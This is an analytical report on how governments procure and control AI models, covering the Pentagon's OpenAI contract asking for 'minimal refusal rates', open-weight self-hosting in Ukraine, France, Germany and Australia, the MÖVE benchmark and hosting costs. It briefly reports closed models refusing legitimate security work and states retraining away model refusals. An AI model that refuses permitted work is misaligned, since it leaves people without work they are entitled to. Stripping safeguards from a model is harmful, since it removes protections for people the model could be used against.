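OpenAI signed an agreement covering the military's classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon had been asking OpenAI for models that rarely refuse requests, as well as permissive contract terms, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the military's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One version of the OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

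Everyone agrees that the Pentagon proposed this wording, but OpenAI says it rejected the language. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft and that the signed agreement does not contain the wording. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft.

The Intercept has some evidence to the contrary. Its request excluded drafts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. Both parties also signed a separate paper on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a version P00003. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed to The Intercept that the document it had received was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days after that called the document "not the final version".

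The denials also differ in scope. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, so an earlier one could have included it, whereas OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. The February 27 contract keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The lawyer promised the correct version of P00003 but gave no date. Until it appears, the documents show what terms the Pentagon wanted but not whether it got them.

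It is also unclear which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean fewer refusals of legitimate questions. The Centers for Disease Control had a legitimate complaint about refusals, and a military medic asking about nerve agents might have the same one. The contract language fits both a model that answers such questions and one that will help with anything.

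OpenAI says its signed agreement bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, control autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions. The first two limits closely resemble the exclusions that Anthropic lost its contract over. The Intercept, however, reads the deal as ultimately allowing any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contract defines the forbidden uses by reference to existing law, but then it would add little to that law. Outsiders can't check, because the government also blacked out a section headed "System Oversight". The documents on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements include no such section.

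### What an "any lawful use" term covers

Hegseth's instruction of January 9 applies to every department contract for AI services, and neither court set it aside. Lin ruled against the penalties imposed on Anthropic but stressed that the department is free to choose its vendors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a term the department considered essential. A company that wants the Pentagon's business can accept the term or try to negotiate exceptions, as OpenAI says it did. Since September, a company that refuses also risks being designated.

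An any-lawful-use term removes the vendor's own limits on use but leaves the legal limits in place. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide what the law allows unless a court intervenes. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has gaps, and a term of this kind lets the government use them.

The term also doesn't set how long the government may keep the model. To be sure of keeping it, the government would need an irrevocable licence, which the vendor cannot cancel. With hosted access, such a licence would be worth little on its own, because the vendor or its partner still runs the servers. If the government also had a copy of the weights, the licence would come close to ownership of that version, though the version would become outdated. Neither the term nor the licence obliges the vendor to change the model's training. An agency could therefore have permission for a use and still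 find that the model refuses to help, which may be why the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for fewer refusals.

### The argument for holding the weights

Grogan (2026) offers a more radical solution in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a paper dated March 9, the day Anthropic went to court. It argues that no government will leave a strategic technology to the discretion of private companies, which have their own usage policies and can run out of money. No vendor can recall weights that a government already has, and Grogan writes that "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms." On this view, open-weight models are the easiest kind for a state to govern, even though they look like a loss of control.

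How far this is right depends on the kind of limit.

| Kind of limit | Claude Gov | An open-weight model on the state's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Two exclusions, which Anthropic could not enforce technically | Licence terms, if there are any; the developer cannot see a breach or take the weights back |
| Training | The model refuses what Anthropic trained it to refuse | The same refusals at first, but the state can train them away |
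| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic could not read | None, unless the state sets up its own |

When a state holds a model's weights, the vendor can no longer monitor the state's use of it, and the vendor's contract terms have little force. But Grogan overstates the case in saying that the state no longer depends on vendor policy, because the developer's decisions about what the model should refuse still apply until the state retrains it. That developer could be a company in another country, working under that country's laws.

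Grogan also wrote that open models had reached frontier performance, but by Raschka's measure the best of them still trailed by months in December. Grogan acknowledges that most of the leading open reasoning models are Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want those on its classified networks. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude with open-weight models, but it turned to OpenAI and xAI for its main classified work.

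The argument is incomplete because Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons was partly a warning that its models were not fit for that use. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposed guardrails came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including where they fail. An army can ignore any such warning in an open-weight model's licence, but doing so will not make the model more reliable. The army would have to find the model's weaknesses through its own tests, and no vendor would share the blame if it missed one.

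### Vendor limits as a check on the state

Grogan treats freedom from vendor policy as a gain for the state, but it may harm the people the state could use the model against. Domestic surveillance used to need large numbers of analysts, who cost money and sometimes objected or talked to the press. A model that can read everything removes much of that restraint. If the law does not yet address surveillance with AI, and the executive decides in secret what the law allows, a vendor's refusal is one of the few obstacles left.

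The D.C. Circuit majority rejected this role for a vendor, writing that balancing the risks of a new technology is the job of the President and the Secretary of War. The democratic argument for this view is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A company's limits can also change with its management or its finances. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

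Anthropic's limits were a weak check. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know. The limits also did not keep AI out of the uses Anthropic had excluded, because the Pentagon had a replacement supplier under contract within a day of Anthropic's refusal. The government has blacked out the text that determines whether that supplier's limits are any stronger.

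The limits did make the Pentagon's requests public. The department had to ask for Anthropic's consent. Anthropic refused, two lawsuits followed, and eventually there was a public record of what the department wanted and why. The OpenAI papers likewise exist because the Pentagon had to put its request to a company in writing. A ministry that runs an open-weight model can remove the model's refusals itself, and unless a law requires it to keep records, journalists may have no documents to request.

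A state that self-hosts would need to replace this check deliberately. A legislature could write exclusions like Anthropic's into law, where they would bind every agency, whichever model or supplier it used. Enforcing them would take inspectors with access to usage logs, test results and a record of every change to the weights. Self-hosting makes this easier because the government holds all of that material and can show it to an inspector without a vendor's permission. Much of the material could also be available to inspectors with a closed model. Anthropic could not access Claude Gov's risk scores, but an inspector with authority over the department's systems could presumably have read them.

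Courts would find it harder to fill the gap. Anthropic could sue because the designation threatened its business, but people under secret surveillance rarely learn of it, so they would struggle to bring a case. The April and September rulings also suggest that some judges will defer to the military even when a well-funded company sues. An inspector who can investigate without waiting for a complaint is therefore the more promising substitute, provided that the officials under inspection cannot dismiss the inspector.

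## Ukraine's preference for models it runs itself

On July 7, 2026, a week after Washington lifted its controls on two Claude models, Ukraine's digital ministry said it would favour AI that it can run on its own servers. Ukraine lacks the Pentagon's power over American vendors, and it is fighting a war in which losing a system at the wrong moment could get people killed. But its best-known AI service still ran on a model that Google hosts, and the national model that was supposed to reduce this dependence is about a year late.

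### A test of where the model runs

In *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026), Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, told Reuters that the choice of a model depends on whether Ukraine can run it on its own infrastructure. If a vendor allows that, Kyslyi said, "there are no restrictions", and the model's country of origin is not the deciding factor. The ministry will limit its use of systems that remain under their provider's control, including the main models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kyslyi said the US order had confirmed that AI sovereignty is necessary.

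Ukraine's preference for models it runs itself predates the order. In Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025), Oleksandr Bornyakov, then a deputy minister, said Ukraine was deliberately avoiding reliance on closed systems such as ChatGPT. The armed forces planned to use AI to coordinate troops and monitor the enemy. Bornyakov also said Ukraine had rejected two families of Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, which seems to conflict with Kyslyi's indifference to where a model comes from. At least one ministry does use Qwen. The government may have changed its mind, or it may apply a stricter rule to its national model than to minor tools.

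### What the Diia assistant sends to Google

About 23 million Ukrainians use Diia, the state's app and website for public services. Its assistant, Diia.AI, opened on the website in September 2025 and in the app in May 2026. Users type requests in everyday language, and the assistant can issue an income or residence certificate or provide a link to pay a traffic fine. The ministry counted 3 million users in the app in the first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). In July the assistant ran on Gemini, through servers in the European Union. Google provided the usage for free, and Kyslyi called the arrangement "interim".

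The ministry put a gateway between users and Gemini, as it describes in *A global case study from Google* (2026). According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the gateway replaces identifying details with neutral placeholders, Gemini processes the altered request, and a government system matches the answer to the right person. If a woman gave her name and tax number and asked for proof of last year's income, Gemini would receive her request with two placeholders. It would identify the service she needs, and Diia's own servers would fetch her records and produce the document. Data from state registries stays out of the cloud, according to the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026).

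A hacker who broke into Google's systems, or a court that ordered Google to hand over stored requests, should therefore find few names and no tax records. The ministry also says in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that Gemini does not store users' data or train on it. Ukraine can't inspect Google's servers to confirm this, but the placeholders limit the damage if the claim is wrong.

The method suits names and numbers, which have a predictable form, but people also identify themselves through what they describe. Diia.AI advises people whose homes the war has damaged, and one of them might mention a village, a ruined bakery and a husband's army unit without giving any name. A filter could easily leave enough detail for someone to work out who was writing. Mixed language makes filtering harder, and Bornyakov told Reuters that people in his home town blend Ukrainian, Russian and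 Bulgarian in a way that existing models handle poorly. The ministry's descriptions of the gateway give no figure for how often it misses something. Even a perfect filter would leave the pattern of requests visible, so a host could see roughly how many people were asking about damaged homes, and when.

Removing personal data also does nothing to keep the service running, and hosting it in the EU would not help against another order like the one in June.

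### Open-weight models already at work

Some tasks depend on the details that Diia's gateway removes. Ukraine's economy ministry checks applications for veterinary licences by comparing names, dates and ID numbers across several documents. If a diploma misspells a surname by one letter, a model that sees only placeholders could miss the error. The ministry runs this check with open-weight models on Nvidia chips in a Ukrainian data centre, according to Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process*.

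A small Qwen model first reads the text in the scanned documents, and the software adds data from government registries. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights, then checks that the application is complete and consistent and that the applicant meets requirements such as minimum age and education. It recommends issuing the licence, rejecting the application or sending it for a closer manual review, and an official makes the decision.

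Google DeepMind calls Gemma's decisions auditable because the system logs every input, output and rule. Staff can use this log to trace a bad recommendation to the documents behind it and correct the rules. But the log does not show why the weights produced that recommendation, and the ministry could keep the same kind of log for a closed model.

The company also reports that Ukrainian law requires all AI systems in public services to work in a closed environment, with no calls to outside services. Diia.AI doesn't work this way, so the rule is probably narrower than the company describes. It may cover only systems that handle personal data.

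### A national model built on Gemma

In June 2025 the digital ministry agreed with Kyivstar, a mobile operator, to build a national language model, which Diia users later named Siaivo ("radiance"). Kyivstar pays for the project and develops the model, while the ministry coordinates experts and the supply of data. They decided from the start to adapt an existing model, and in December 2025 they chose Gemma.

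dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs and Kyivstar have chosen an AI model* (2025) lists the ministry's reasons. Gemma performed well for its size, already handled Ukrainian, could interpret images and came in several sizes. It also had a large tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English breaks Ukrainian words into many fragments, which makes every answer slower and more expensive. Finally, developers had already built two Ukrainian models, Lapa LLM and MamayLM, on Gemma.

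Kyslyi said the ministry had compared Gemma with several other open models, including Mistral's and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Gemma and Mistral's models matched hosted ones on many tests, he told Marchandon and Lo Nostro, but he gave no scores and did not explain why Gemma came out ahead of Mistral. The existing Ukrainian versions of Gemma may have decided the choice, since they showed that it adapts well to the language. Google's American origin apparently counted in its favour too. *Kyivstar and Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation Select Google Gemma* (2025), from Kyivstar's parent company VEON, says the choice strengthens ties with the United States, where Kyivstar had listed its shares that August.

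Siaivo did not come out in autumn 2026. The partners first promised a version by December 2025, then a public test in late spring (Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком. Як Україна створює національний ШІ*). In June the team was still finishing a trial model with 4 billion weights, to practise training and testing before paying for a larger one. The next target was mid-November. In August the new minister, Oksana Ferchuk, moved the test version to the end of December and public access to January 2027 (Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*). On November 9 the developers were still recruiting volunteers to correct scanned archive documents for the training data (InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026)).

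No public service uses Siaivo yet. Planned uses include an assistant for schools, tools for analysing legislation and, eventually, Diia.AI, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). However, Ferchuk said she did not think the model would be connected with Diia. She was answering a question about how the public would access it, so she may have meant only that it would have its own website. If she meant that Diia.AI would not use Siaivo, then no successor to the "interim" Gemini has been announced.

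More than 70 experts are assessing Siaivo's language, handling of culture and history, ethical and legal soundness, and technical quality. They check for invented facts, disinformation and discriminatory answers, and the team compares the model with others on automated tests. If the experts dislike an answer about, say, the status of Crimea, the team can retrain the model.

The team trains the model on Google's chips outside Ukraine and plans to move the finished version to local data centres. A US order could therefore interrupt training. More than 90 institutions are contributing data, including court registries and archives. VEON promises that sensitive national data will stay in Ukraine, but it can keep that promise only if the team leaves such data out of the training set. The team also plans to publish the basic model, which is another reason to leave the data out, since models sometimes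 reproduce fragments of their training text.

### How far models are interchangeable

"The model is essentially a commodity," Kyslyi told Reuters, meaning that Ukraine could work with any provider whose technology it can run under its own control. This fits the licence checks well. The economy ministry tested several open models for them, and if a better one appears, the ministry can run the same applications through it and compare the recommendations. The registries, rules and logs around the model would stay the same.

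It probably also holds for much translation and summarising. InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026) describes a public ranking, launched by the digital ministry in August, of how well models handle Ukrainian. The tests cover translation, reading comprehension, school examination questions and following instructions. A Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights was among the leaders, alongside Lapa and MamayLM. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that makes MamayLM, has released new versions with 12 and 27 billion weights, so Ukrainian agencies that want a locally adapted model don't have to wait for Siaivo.

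Ukraine's decision to spend more than a year building its own model suggests that models are not fully interchangeable. Misha Nestor, Kyivstar's chief product officer, told Reuters that the flaws of existing models show up quickly in real applications, and mentioned mistranslated legal documents. Switching also takes more work once an agency has adapted a model. According to the OECD, Ukraine fine-tuned Gemini on material from its Diia services. It would have to repeat that work on a replacement.

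Kyslyi himself was more cautious in an interview published on June 10, two days before the US order. He told Шевченко (2026), in *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*, that it was hard to compete with the big OpenAI and Anthropic models on answer quality, but that open models were good enough for most tasks and keeping data in Ukraine mattered more. He also argued that a small model connected to the right sources can answer well. That is plausible for questions about benefits or permits, where the answer is in a document, but sources help less when the model has to work out something that nobody has written down.

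One example of such work is finding flaws in military software before Russian hackers do. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, but the gap is wider for Ukraine because the models it runs are much smaller. Gemma 3 27B has about a fortieth as many weights as Amazon Ergo. A larger open-weight model would narrow the gap if Ukraine had the machines to run it. In June, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) reported a plan to build some, but in August Kyivstar was still weighing the investment, according to Delo.ua's *"Київстар" може долучитися до створення суверенної ШІ-інфраструктури України*.

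Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found in July. Ukraine should probably use hosted models for defensive work that reveals no secrets and keep an open-weight model ready for everything else. Kyslyi's policy allows this, since it limits provider-controlled systems without banning them. Ukraine already relies on software from the American company Palantir to analyse Russian strikes and set priorities for clearing mines.

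A state that hosts its own model takes over work that the vendor would otherwise do, and in Ukraine some of that work is unusually hard. Bornyakov expects attackers to target the national model as soon as it is released, and the team is preparing defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the material a model processes. Russia also bombs the power grid and other infrastructure. In February the digital ministry said that moving government data from local facilities to Google's cloud had protected it from missiles. Copies of a model's weights are easy to store abroad, but a service that runs only in Ukraine stops if a missile destroys its servers and there are no spares.

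### Closed models on the state's own servers

A closed model could pass Kyslyi's test if the vendor installed it on Ukrainian servers. The on-premises version of Gemini is an obvious candidate because Diia.AI already uses Gemini. Ukraine would have to find machines to run it and would probably lose the free usage. It would gain protection against a remote shutdown, but the policy as Kyslyi described it includes no right to inspect the weights.

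France has gone further with this kind of arrangement. Its armed forces ministry gave the French company Mistral a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, according to Army Recognition. The armed forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, may use Mistral's models, software and services (Reuters' *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026)). The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work. The uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running an experimental robotics unit (Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026)).

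Mistral promised to deploy its products on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", and to fine-tune models on defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Public accounts of the agreement do not specify whether AMIAD may examine the weights, see the original training data or keep the models after the three years.

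Because the models run on its own machines, AMIAD should be able to test them on classified questions without sending those questions to Mistral's servers, and to log how the forces use them. Mistral publishes the weights of some models, and AMIAD can study and alter those without asking. For any model that Mistral keeps closed, AMIAD's rights depend on the contract and on whether Mistral seals the weights, as Google does on its locked Gemini server. "Full control" could describe an arrangement in which AMIAD can study the weights or one in which it can't.

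France's supplier, Mistral, is a French company under French law, which is an advantage Ukraine can't copy. If Mistral refused to support a system the army needed, the French government could pressure it. If Ukraine relied on a foreign vendor's closed model and an export order stopped the updates, it would have no weights to retrain in the meantime.

France is trying to avoid depending on a single supplier, even a domestic one. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the country's arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to push contractors towards open architectures. These let the army add or replace components from different suppliers, including AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. An open architecture would make a model easier to replace, but it would not give the army the right to inspect it.

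## Government platforms in Germany and Australia

A government that runs open-weight models has to choose them, test them, maintain the servers and deal with faults, work that a vendor would do for closed models. Germany's federal IT centre, ITZBund, does this work for the whole federal administration through a platform called KIPITZ. Australia leaves most of it to vendors and connects its agencies to their models through a government service called GovAI.

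### KIPITZ

Any German federal agency can use KIPITZ. It has ready-made tools for transcription, accessibility and searching an agency's own documents, and agencies can build others or pay ITZBund to do so. About 50 models were available on ITZBund's own servers in October 2025, according to *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026), a comparison of seven German public-sector systems. Each agency chooses which models to use, agrees with ITZBund on how many GPUs (the chips that run the models) it needs, and pays for them. ITZBund operates the GPUs. Agencies can also connect to models in a commercial cloud for first experiments and non-critical work. The finance ministry has a separate instance that is allowed to handle documents at Germany's lowest classification level.

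The best public clue to which models KIPITZ uses is a benchmark called MÖVE, which included the models the platform was running in April 2026. The benchmark's list is mostly open-weight families such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and gpt-oss, but it doesn't mark which ones came from KIPITZ. ITZBund developed the platform in-house as closed-source software, according to heise's *Invisible Revolution*. Outsiders therefore can't read the code that connects the models to government documents, even though they can download the same kinds of model.

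A government paper from April 2024, published by the transparency site FragDenStaat (2024), proposed that ITZBund launch quickly on Microsoft's Azure cloud and move to its own hardware later. Tiemann and Wachsmann report that in 2025 Hamburg and Munich still ran their assistants on OpenAI models through Azure, while Hesse ran a single open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, on five GPUs.

KIPITZ is now due to move again. In May 2026 the digital ministry awarded a contract for a national AI platform, worth up to €250 million according to *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026). T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) names KIPITZ among the first applications and says the platform will run on Deutsche Telekom's infrastructure. *A milestone for digital sovereignty*, from the cloud provider STACKIT, reports that a second group, which includes STACKIT, also won an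 award. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of "infrastructure that we control ourselves", but a private company will own and operate at least part of it. KIPITZ therefore seems to be moving from self-hosting towards renting, though the hosts are German and the government could take the models elsewhere.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Digital sovereignty and large language models in federal administration* found that German federal agencies mostly use large language models to support their staff, so an outage would probably not stop their work. Avoiding dependence on Nvidia, an American company, would be harder. The full study, BMDS's *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, cites estimates that Nvidia has 92% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

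### The MÖVE benchmark

An agency choosing among 50 models needs a way to compare them. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) observe that German agencies often choose models based on press coverage or country of origin. The researchers, who work at the state-owned security printer Bundesdruckerei, tested 39 models on German administrative texts. Three have proprietary licences (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and Mistral Large 2.1), and the rest are open-weight.

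The models had to summarise documents, answer questions about a given text, and list a document's main topics. The material included EU laws, Swiss court rulings, ministry publications and a small set of documents that experts had summarised by hand. Dalerci and colleagues kept the source of some of it secret so that developers would not train future models on the test.

A summary's score is the average of four measures. Two use language models to compare its meaning with a reference summary, and a third checks whether it is in German, a requirement some small models often failed. For the fourth, GPT-4o Mini acts as a judge, breaking both summaries into individual claims and checking which claims in each one the other supports. If a summary makes eight claims and the reference supports six, the summary is 75% accurate. If it covers six of the reference's ten claims, it is 60% complete. The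 formula combines these into a score of 0.67. For question answering, the judge also checks whether the source text supports each claim in the answer and whether irrelevant passages caused errors.

| Task | Best open-weight model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Models statistically level with the leader, including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Mistral Large 3: 0.780 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 1 |
| Questions | GPT-OSS 120B: 0.703 | 0.692 | 11th place | 16 |
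| Topics | Gemma 2 9B: 0.671 | 0.641 | 0.638 | 7 |

On each task, at least one open-weight model beat both OpenAI models, though the margins were small. Mistral Large 2.1 scored highest on questions, 0.001 points ahead of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. GPT-4o Mini had the highest average across the three tasks, 0.699, but was statistically tied with nine other models. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.696 and is small enough to run on a good workstation.

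A model can have a serious weakness that its average score doesn't show. Qwen3 4B ranked first at answering questions about short administrative passages but 20th when the text was a whole law. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two sets of summaries but 27th on the Swiss rulings. An agency that processes legislation should test models on legislation, whatever their overall ranking.

The judge also introduces uncertainty. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same answers, agreement among the three judges fell below the usual standard of reliability on every measure except the factual correctness of answers to questions. The researchers found no sign that judges favoured their own model's answers. They sensibly recommend reading the results as broad tiers.

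MÖVE also covers some governance topics. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini were the most accurate at stating German parties' positions on particular issues, but their 67% accuracy is too low for a ministry to rely on. No model wrote clearly against the values in Germany's constitution, though the two scoring methods ranked the models very differently.

MÖVE shows that open-weight models can match an older commercial model on routine paperwork, which is much of what agencies want. Its comparison with OpenAI is dated, since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-4o Mini in July 2024, whereas Mistral Large 3 is from December 2025. Dalerci and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model and none of OpenAI's newer closed models, so MÖVE does not show how KIPITZ's models compare with the best closed ones, which are still some months ahead of the best open ones.

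It also leaves out agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and programming, although Materna's *AI initiative for the federal government* (2025) describes a pilot that uses KIPITZ to help write software. The researchers didn't test resistance to attack. They switched off optional safety filters where they could, so an agency can't tell from the scores how often a model would refuse a legitimate request or comply with a harmful one. They also didn't measure whether civil servants work faster or better with a high-scoring model.

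### GovAI

Australia's Department of Finance launched GovAI in July 2025. Its Model Brokerage gives an agency's software a single connection to models from several vendors, so the agency doesn't have to negotiate a contract with each. GovAI's *What is the Model Brokerage service?* lists GPT-4o, Claude, Amazon's Nova and models from Cohere and Stability AI. The department's *APS AI Plan*, a May 2026 briefing, adds Mistral, and iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reports a further expansion in July. GovAI Chat, a ready-made assistant for civil servants, began a trial for up to 5,000 people in April 2026.

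GPT-4o, Claude and Nova are closed. Mistral, Google and Nvidia each publish the weights of some models, so the vendor's name alone does not show whether a model is open-weight. GovAI also has a hosting service that gives an agency its own Azure or Amazon account with open-source models and fine-tuning, though Microsoft or Amazon still runs the machines. *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reports that in July the department asked suppliers about platforms that combine leading closed models with hosted open-source ones, so Australia may want more open-source models. The department was also looking for a possible replacement for GovAI Chat that could serve about 200,000 people.

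GovAI calls the models in its Brokerage "approved" but does not name an approver for each one. The service itself is subject to several checks, none of which requires anyone to examine a model's weights. Government-registered assessors have examined the Brokerage's infrastructure for use with information up to the PROTECTED level. The Department of Finance's information security delegate must authorise each trial of GovAI Chat, and a programme board decides when the service is ready for more users. To use the Brokerage, an agency needs a low-risk purpose, its own risk assessment and a senior official to sign the agreement.

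Replacing a model is fairly simple, at least technically. Each request names a model, and the gateway forwards the request to it. To switch from GPT-4o to Claude, an agency changes that name, reruns its tests and adjusts any instructions that the new model handles differently. Marcel Gabriel, an official at the department, explained in *Finance leaves GovAI door ajar to sovereign models* that GovAI keeps models separate from the interface so it can add more models over time.

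The gateway protects Australia better against a dispute with one vendor than against a decision by the US government, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Nvidia are all American. Running Claude in an Australian data centre keeps the data in the country, but Lutnick's June letter restricted access by foreigners wherever they were. If a similar order covered every American vendor, GovAI would be left with Mistral and a few others, running on servers owned by Microsoft and Amazon.

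### Fixed versions and corrections

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested, so an agency wants the model to stay the same afterwards. Self-hosting makes this possible because the weights are a file that does not change unless someone replaces it. The agency also has to record everything else that affects the answers, such as the software that runs the model, its settings, its standing instructions and how far the operator has compressed the weights to save memory. Dalerci and colleagues tested many of their models in compressed form, and another version of the same model might score differently.

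A fixed version also keeps its faults. If researchers discover a jailbreak, the developer may correct it in the next release, but someone at ITZBund has to notice the release, load the new model beside the old one, run the same tests on both and decide whether to switch. In the meantime, the software around the model needs security patches, and at least a short test is worth repeating after each one. The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt makes some of this work public. DCC-BS's *Hosted Models & AI APIs* lists each open model it hosts as active, deactivated or retired, and the canton makes its final choice after tests on its own hardware.

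When a vendor corrects a hosted model for everyone at once, it can also make the model worse for some customers, as Anthropic's stricter filter for Fable 5 did for programmers in July. Many vendors offer numbered versions that stay the same for a limited time. For its US government cloud, Microsoft sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch and notifies customers at least 60 days before it. After that date, requests to the old version return errors, according to *AI Foundry Model Availability*, jinlee794's unofficial tracker of Azure's models. An agency that needs a year to certify such a version would get about six months' use out of it.

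MÖVE itself has this problem, because its judge, GPT-4o Mini, is a hosted model. Even with every setting fixed, the judge gave slightly different scores when the researchers repeated a test. If OpenAI retires the model, they will need a new judge, and their experiment suggests that a new judge would score the same answers differently. An open-weight judge on their own servers would have been safer for a benchmark they intend to keep running for years.

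### Who finds and repairs faults

| Fault | KIPITZ | GovAI's Brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in an agency's work | The agency's staff notice; ITZBund or the agency changes the instructions, retrains the model or replaces it | The agency's staff notice; they change the instructions or the model, but only the vendor can correct the original |
| A jailbreak | ITZBund adds a filter or installs a newer model | The vendor can fix it for everyone; the agency still needs its own filters |
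| A security flaw in the software that runs the model | ITZBund installs the patch | The cloud company installs the patch |
| A failure of the gateway or portal | ITZBund | The GovAI team |

In both countries the agency's own staff are most likely to notice a bad answer. By default the Brokerage records only the time, the model and the number of tokens, so the GovAI team would not see the answer, and the vendors do not keep the requests. Agencies therefore still have to check a hosted model's output. Those that want to investigate complaints should ask for fuller logs, which GovAI allows.

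The countries differ more in what they can do after finding a fault. ITZBund can retrain a model or return to last month's version without asking anyone, but it needs people who know how. An Australian agency can report the fault and wait, or switch to another vendor's model. The vendor will probably fix a common fault faster than ITZBund would, since many customers will complain, but nobody outside Germany has much reason to fix a rare fault that matters only to, say, German pension law.

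### When self-hosting costs less

Suppose a ministry has 5,000 staff who each make 10 requests a day, 20 working days a month, for a total of a million requests a month. Assume that a typical request is to summarise a document like the ones experts summarised for MÖVE, which average about 3,000 words, with summaries of about 330. Vendors charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. At two tokens per German word, each request takes about 6,000 tokens of input and 700 of output, so the ministry uses about 6.7 billion tokens a month.

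GovAI passes on the vendors' rates, but its public description doesn't list them, so the prices below are round assumptions that a real ministry should replace with its own quotations. If a closed model costs €2 per million input tokens and €10 per million output tokens, a request costs 1.2 cents for input and 0.7 cents for output, or 1.9 cents. The ministry then pays €19,000 a month.

To self-host, it buys two servers with four GPUs each. Dalerci and colleagues ran all but the largest open-weight models on four GPUs or fewer. The staff in this table are in addition to the people who would build and test applications either way.

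| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | €150,000 each, lasting five years | €5,000 |
| Power, cooling and space | €1,000 per server | €2,000 |
| Three technicians | €96,000 a year each | €24,000 |
| Total | | €31,000 |

The hosted model costs 1.9 cents a request and the other option costs €31,000 a month, so the two cost the same at 1.63 million requests, or about 11 billion tokens, a month. To reach that volume, each staff member would have to make 16 requests a day instead of 10. At its present volume, the ministry saves €12,000 a month by using the hosted model.

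Idle servers push the break-even point up. If one server can handle three requests a second, it can handle 7.8 million a month running day and night. Civil servants send nearly all their requests in about 160 working hours a month, so at break-even the two servers use only a tenth of their capacity. The ministry still needs both, because demand averages 2.8 requests a second in those hours and might double on a busy morning. If demand triples, two servers are too few. A third would raise the monthly cost to €34,500 and the break-even point to about 1.8 million requests. At that volume, however, triple the average demand would exceed the capacity of three servers. With a fourth, the ministry pays €38,000 and breaks even only at 2 million requests, using 6% of the servers' capacity. Work that can wait until night, such as summarising an archive, would use the same machines for little more than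 the price of electricity.

Technicians account for more than three quarters of the cost, which is a good reason to share a platform. Two ministries of this size could manage with three servers and the same three technicians. Together they would pay €34,500 a month, compared with €38,000 for the hosted model.

Self-hosting looks much worse on price when compared with renting an open-weight model. The study that American Action Forum cites found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones, which would put a rented request at about 0.3 cents. If demand doubles at peak times, each server can handle about 860,000 office-hours requests a month and costs €3,500 a month to own and run, or 0.4 cents per request before paying a technician. On these assumptions, self-hosting would cost more than renting however many office-hours requests the ministry had. A ministry that self-hosted anyway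 would be paying for control over its data and its model, and should decide how much that control is worth.

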